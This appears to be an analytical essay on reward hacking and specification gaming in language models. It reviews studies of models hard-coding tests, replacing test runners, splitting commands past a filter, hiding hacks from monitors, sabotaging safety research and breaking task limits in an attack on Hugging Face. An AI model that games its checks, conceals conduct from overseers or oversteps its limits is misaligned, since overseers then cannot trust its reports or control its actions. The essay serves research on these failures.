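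We could call all six cases unwanted behaviour and make no further distinction. This is close to Kästner's advice to ask whether a model is good enough for its use, and it may be all that matters to the person with the bad summary. But it leaves out information that helps a developer choose a fix. More training on good captions is a reasonable response to the blender, while more training on the same ratings would make the flattery worse. The tank detector needs photographs taken in all kinds of weather, and the hard-coding agent needs tests that it can't see.

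The broad label is easier to defend when the developers never decided what they wanted. If nobody at the company decided how much the assistant should reassure people, users can still object that it reassures them too much. But the developers had no purpose for it to defeat, and collecting better ratings won't help until somebody decides what the raters should look for.

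## What the pattern shows about its cause

Developers need to know what caused a behaviour before they can choose a repair, and people who report gaming often draw a conclusion about its cause. When METR described o3's cheating in 2025, it concluded that the models understood what users wanted but "seem misaligned with the user's goals". Set out in steps, the inference runs roughly as follows:

1. The system satisfied a check and defeated the check's purpose.
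2. It could have worked honestly and it understood what people wanted, so neither incapacity nor misunderstanding explains what it did.
3. Training has therefore given it a disposition to satisfy checks, which it will carry into other tasks.

The first step is often easy to establish, but very different causes can produce the same mismatch. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a healthcare screening system that predicted the cost of patients' care. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less, and the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The system met its objective and defeated its purpose, but its developers had trained it to predict costs, and that explains the mismatch without assuming the system was disposed to satisfy checks.

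The second step argues by elimination, so it is only as good as its list of alternatives. The disqualification warning made o3 try real improvements, which is fair evidence against misunderstanding. But a model might also copy an example, or recognise a trick in general but not in its own work. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports something like the latter in a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. After learning to game its tests despite instructions not to, the model still identified the tricks as gaming when the researchers asked, but it described its own use of them as a way of preventing gaming. It is hard to say whether such a model understands what it is doing.

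### Before and after reasoning training

If training creates the disposition, models should game more after the training than before. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this with their eight settings, including the sales, data-entry and email tasks described earlier. In a fourth, a customer-service agent must give every customer a link for rating the conversation but is able to omit it when the customer is angry. Two more use LiveCodeBench problems, easy in one setting and hard in the other, and each problem has one wrong test. In the last two, models answer multiple-choice questions after reading that a wrong answer, or an action nobody would want, will earn the higher score. Every leading model gamed at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 gamed most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 gamed least often.

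The researchers then compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was the first after further training with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning on problems such as mathematics and code. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, at rates 32 to 170 percent higher than the first model's. The smallest rise was in a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate the output of two reasoning models. On average, the rate rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, as one would expect if models carry over habits from training environments that often involve code.

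This is the best evidence for the third step, but some of the rise may come from greater ability. Several of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the data-entry task to game it, so a model could start gaming it just by becoming competent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the training environments of the leading models. They say they can't tell how much of the gaming comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that training teaches.

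Increasing reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models gamed more at high effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them and every model had at least one setting in which the effect reversed. If gaming were a hasty reflex, longer reasoning might have reduced it. With more reasoning, the Claude models logged fewer invalid sales, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro logged more. The Claude models' overall gaming rates were at or near their highest when they didn't reason at all.

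Two changes to the prompt reduced gaming. In the three settings with impossible tasks, telling models what to do if they got stuck sharply lowered the gaming rate for the OpenAI and xAI models, but the rate stayed level or rose slightly for the others. In the data-entry setting, the same instruction lowered the rate to below 3 percent for every model except Grok, which fell to 7 percent. Forbidding the specific exploit nearly ended gaming in the sales setting but helped less with the coding problems. The researchers expect such prohibitions to work less well in ordinary use, because users won't know which exploits to forbid. If the models are disposed to satisfy checks, a sentence or two in the prompt can often outweigh that disposition.

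### What else a model learns when it learns to game

Anthropic reported a much broader effect in November 2025. It trained models on coding environments from its own production training that had known loopholes. It told the models about the loopholes in the prompt, or first trained them on synthetic documents (invented articles and papers describing the tricks). In tests unrelated to coding, models that learned to use the loopholes sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow behaviour produces broad misbehaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the study and reproduce it at the UK's AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

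Three groups have since looked for the same effect in open models: Golechha and colleagues, Jose and Stastny (2026) in *Shallow Beliefs*, and Yudelson and Ivanov in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*.

| Study | Models | How the models learned of the exploits | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Prompt or synthetic documents | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, two sizes each | Prompt or synthetic documents | Some, varying by model and test |
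| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt, with synthetic documents in some runs | Clear increase |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | Found them during training | Almost none |

In the reproduction by Golechha and colleagues, much of the effect came from one test. The model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its role if one more human manager turns out to have broken the rules, so it has a reason to frame a colleague. One Olmo model framed a colleague 65 percent of the time but misbehaved at most 5.5 percent of the time on each of the other three tests. A comparison model trained with the loopholes closed also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour.

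Jose and Stastny trained Llama on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The runs that learned to game the tests later did worse on evaluations of blackmail, framing a colleague and other misconduct. They then repeated the training with an added instruction that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". These models also learned to game the tests, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to do so. (This technique is called inoculation prompting, and it was among the measures that worked for Anthropic.) So two models can exploit the same tests in the same way when only one has learned to misbehave more widely, and an observer who saw only the exploits couldn't tell which one.

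The added instruction arguably changes what the model is doing. If the prompt makes passing the tests the only goal, special-casing them no longer violates the request, and the model needn't learn that it is a system that breaks rules. But this can't be the full explanation. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same attitude in advance, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that portrayed gaming as a useful way to find weak tests. The resulting model described gaming and its own hacks favorably. After the same reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than the models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with their 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny also note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in their models.

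Yudelson and Ivanov's models had to discover the exploits themselves, and found many. One habitually wrote a sentence such as "but we can cheat" before looking for a way to do it. After training, both models gamed unfamiliar coding tasks more than before, yet they scored close to zero on the misalignment tests that Anthropic had used, except for one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. The researchers also told the models during training that gaming was evil, hoping to provoke wider misbehaviour, but the models kept gaming without getting worse in other ways.

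Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks and a slight inclination to use them, rather than a general drive. In a maze task, a model could have searched the computer for the file that computed its reward. It exploited the file the few times it found it, but it seldom looked. They acknowledge that longer or more varied training might have produced something more general. They also suspect that synthetic documents matter, because a model trained on documents that present "reward hacking" as a single trait may associate it with a malicious character.

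The third step of the inference therefore needs a narrower conclusion. Training that rewards gaming seems to make models game similar tasks, but whether it changes their behavior elsewhere depends on the model and how the model learned about the tricks.

### Gaming that no reward taught

A model can game a task in use without having earned reward for something similar in training. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* reports an example with GPT-4o-mini, in which the researchers had removed every special-cased solution from the training data. A developer who audited that data for faulty rewards would have found none. One of the researchers read ten of the remaining reasoning traces and found that seven looked innocent, two were clearly suspicious and one was borderline. Only 20 percent of all the traces mentioned that a test was wrong.

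Training on documents about gaming can also change how often a model does it. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to game tasks but never demonstrated it, and found that such documents could raise or lower the rate of gaming. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, describe the results as preliminary. In experiments by Golechha and colleagues, similar documents taught models the tricks but mostly didn't make the models more likely to use them until reinforcement learning began.

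A model may also game a test by copying examples it has been shown. In the multi-agent study, Hu and colleagues at Meta and Duke University gave coding agents several programs written for other tasks by an agent that had learned to game its tests. All of these programs had passed. A new program counted as gaming if it contained one of three known tricks, passed an evaluator that the tricks could fool, and failed one that they couldn't. After seeing ten examples that included a file that made failing tests appear as passes, Claude Opus 4.7 produced such programs 84.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for GPT-5.5. Neither model was trained between seeing the examples and writing its programs, so the examples must account for most of what Claude did, although its earlier training may have made it likely to follow them.

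The choice of trick made a large difference. When the ten examples came from an agent that mainly made the program exit before a test could fail, Claude's rate was 18.6 percent. The researchers point out that the file in the first case looks like ordinary, reusable test equipment, while a sudden exit has no obvious connection to solving the problem. Some of the copying may therefore have been an honest mistake about the file's purpose, an explanation the second step was supposed to rule out.

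*Confusion around the term reward hacking* shows how easily a reader can assume that a faulty reward caused the behaviour. It discusses a paper on models that cheat at chess. That paper explains specification gaming with examples of flawed training rewards, then demonstrates cheating on a task set in the prompt. It doesn't examine how the models were trained or claim to, but a reader could think it had.

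### Solving the task or seeking the reward

Alex Turner argues that the known cases don't show a disposition to pursue reward. He says that language models find unintended solutions to tasks, such as hard-coding the answers to tests, whereas a system that pursued reward for its own sake would instead do things like interfere with the mechanism that computes its reward or search for whatever output its reward model scores highest.

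Turner's main evidence is an experiment by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. Turner counts 8 such rewrites in 33,000 trials. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats the same experiment as more concerning, because some models tampered without being trained to. Neither retraining them not to game the tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. The review also cautions that such a sequence of tasks may never arise naturally. Both readings fit the results, since a behaviour can be very rare and still persist after attempts to remove it.

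One reply to Turner accepts that models such as o3 probably wouldn't tamper with their own reward, but argues that they want to "solve the task" in a sense that includes tampering with tests. They sometimes invent tricks that training never rewarded. Their goal would then be closer to the reward than to what people intended, and if this tendency grew, it could be dangerous for much the same reasons as pursuing reward itself.

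Tampering is also only one sign of reward-seeking. A model could do ordinary things because it expected reward for them. Turner agrees, and says nobody has a reliable way to test for this. Even if a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it could have any of several motives. He also thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models now understand what reward is before reinforcement learning starts, so training could reinforce thoughts about reward.

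There are some signs of a mild form. Yudelson and Ivanov's trained models did better than untrained ones on tests of reward-seeking, mostly where the task resembled their training or the scoring was obvious. A commenter on their post who reports similar work at OpenAI says a model there "generally seemed pretty reward seeker-y" but never took on a malicious persona.

The difference would affect the remedy. If a model cheats because it is strongly driven to complete its task, an approved way to report that it can't might be enough to stop the cheating. A model driven by reward would use that option only when the expected score for reporting was at least as high as for cheating.

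### A broken test like any other

An engineer could reasonably say that the gaming comes from badly built tests and that there is no motive to find. Much of the measured gaming happened in broken environments. The agents in *EvilGenie*, for example, hard-coded answers far more often when the tests rejected valid solutions. Dharna and colleagues recommend repairing a loose environment, as an engineer would anyway. METR likewise favours patching the scoring code over punishing the model when a monitor catches an exploit in training.

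Fixing the training environment can also prevent the wider harm. Jose and Stastny trained some models on a version of their environment with the loopholes closed. Those models never learned to game and showed no comparable rise in misbehaviour. If every training environment were that sound, there might be little gaming or wider misbehaviour to explain.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) takes the opposite view, that gaming is no longer "a mere collection of localized implementation bugs", because large models can reason about how people evaluate them. Several cases support this:

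- Yudelson and Ivanov built an environment whose tests a model couldn't overwrite or special-case, and expected it to need real reasoning. GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.
- Kimi split a forbidden command into two harmless-looking pieces and so got past a filter against gaming.
- OpenAI found, according to METR, that training a model not to exploit a task can lead it to cheat in ways that a monitor is less able to detect.
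- In two of the four models that Hu and colleagues at Meta and Duke trained on coding tasks, the written reasoning hid or disguised nearly every confirmed hack, although nothing in the training rewarded concealment.

Each of these cases still depended on a hole in the environment. GPT-OSS could replace a system program only because somebody had left it the permission to do so. But the holes don't explain why two models behave differently in the same environment. Yudelson and Ivanov's trained models gamed unfamiliar tasks more often than the untrained versions did, and the tasks had the same holes for both, so the difference must lie in the models. By the same reasoning, when one model games a task with a faulty test but not the same task with a sound test, the difference must lie in the test.

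The two explanations therefore address different questions and imply repairs at different times. Closing a loophole before training can stop a model from learning to exploit it. Closing it after training protects that environment, but the model keeps what it has learned and may try it in the next one. An ordinary bug in a test suite doesn't produce a program that searches for bugs in other suites.

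### When the system breaks an explicit limit

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) linked the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents mainly to their interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. The attack therefore fits awkwardly under a definition of specification gaming based on the letter of an objective, because an agent that breaks a limit in its instructions has not satisfied them.

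A student who breaks into a teacher's office to read the marking scheme has committed a burglary in order to cheat, and neither word alone covers what the student did. The attack similarly seems to need two descriptions. It was part of an attempt at specification gaming, aimed at the scorer, and it was also a plain violation of the task's limits. The second description is more useful for understanding the harm, since Hugging Face hadn't set the evaluation and had no interest in its score.

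The engineer's explanation covers part of this case too. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, so a sounder benchmark would have removed one reason to look for workarounds. But the impossibility of a task doesn't explain why an agent goes outside its limits instead of giving up.

METR's inquiry can't show how the agents acquired that persistence, because it didn't cover earlier incidents in training. METR wants companies to investigate which "motives" drove the misbehaviour in serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Answering those questions requires access to training records and experiments on the models, because the conduct alone is compatible with several answers.

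### What METR infers about severe risk

In 2023 Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems game specifications, but no evidence that the results had ever been catastrophic. Gaming could cause large-scale harm only if a system's goal looked good enough for people to deploy the system where the stakes were high, and then diverged extremely from what they intended.

METR's view in 2025 was consistent with this. It called the cheating it had seen "relatively benign (if annoying)", because the models described their tricks openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. It had two larger worries. First, developers may hope to have AI systems do alignment research. Success there is harder to measure than in research that makes models more capable, so gaming could hold alignment research back more. Second, a model that shared its developers' aims would be unlikely to game its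 tasks during training, while a misaligned one might do so and collect the reward, so training could favour the misaligned model. Anthropic's results, and those of Jose and Stastny, give the second worry some support, but Yudelson and Ivanov's models show that this doesn't always happen.

By June 2026, METR had detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It still didn't think the model could fully automate AI research or was far more capable than other leading models. For now, METR considers limited capability a more important protection against catastrophe than alignment, but it expects alignment to matter more as capability grows.

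METR also drew some reassurance from how visible the misbehaviour was. OpenAI had monitored its internal use of the model, refrained from training against its written reasoning, and told METR about incidents. METR reasons that if these practices exposed cheating, they would probably expose something worse as well. It could become more worried if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. The July attack came after this evaluation, and one of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

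METR's reassurance is about OpenAI's monitoring, not the model's aims. Frequent visible cheating shows only that the monitoring catches visible cheating. A fall in the rate wouldn't by itself support METR's concern, because the model might have stopped cheating rather than started hiding it. METR says that telling these apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which the usual evaluation before release doesn't provide.
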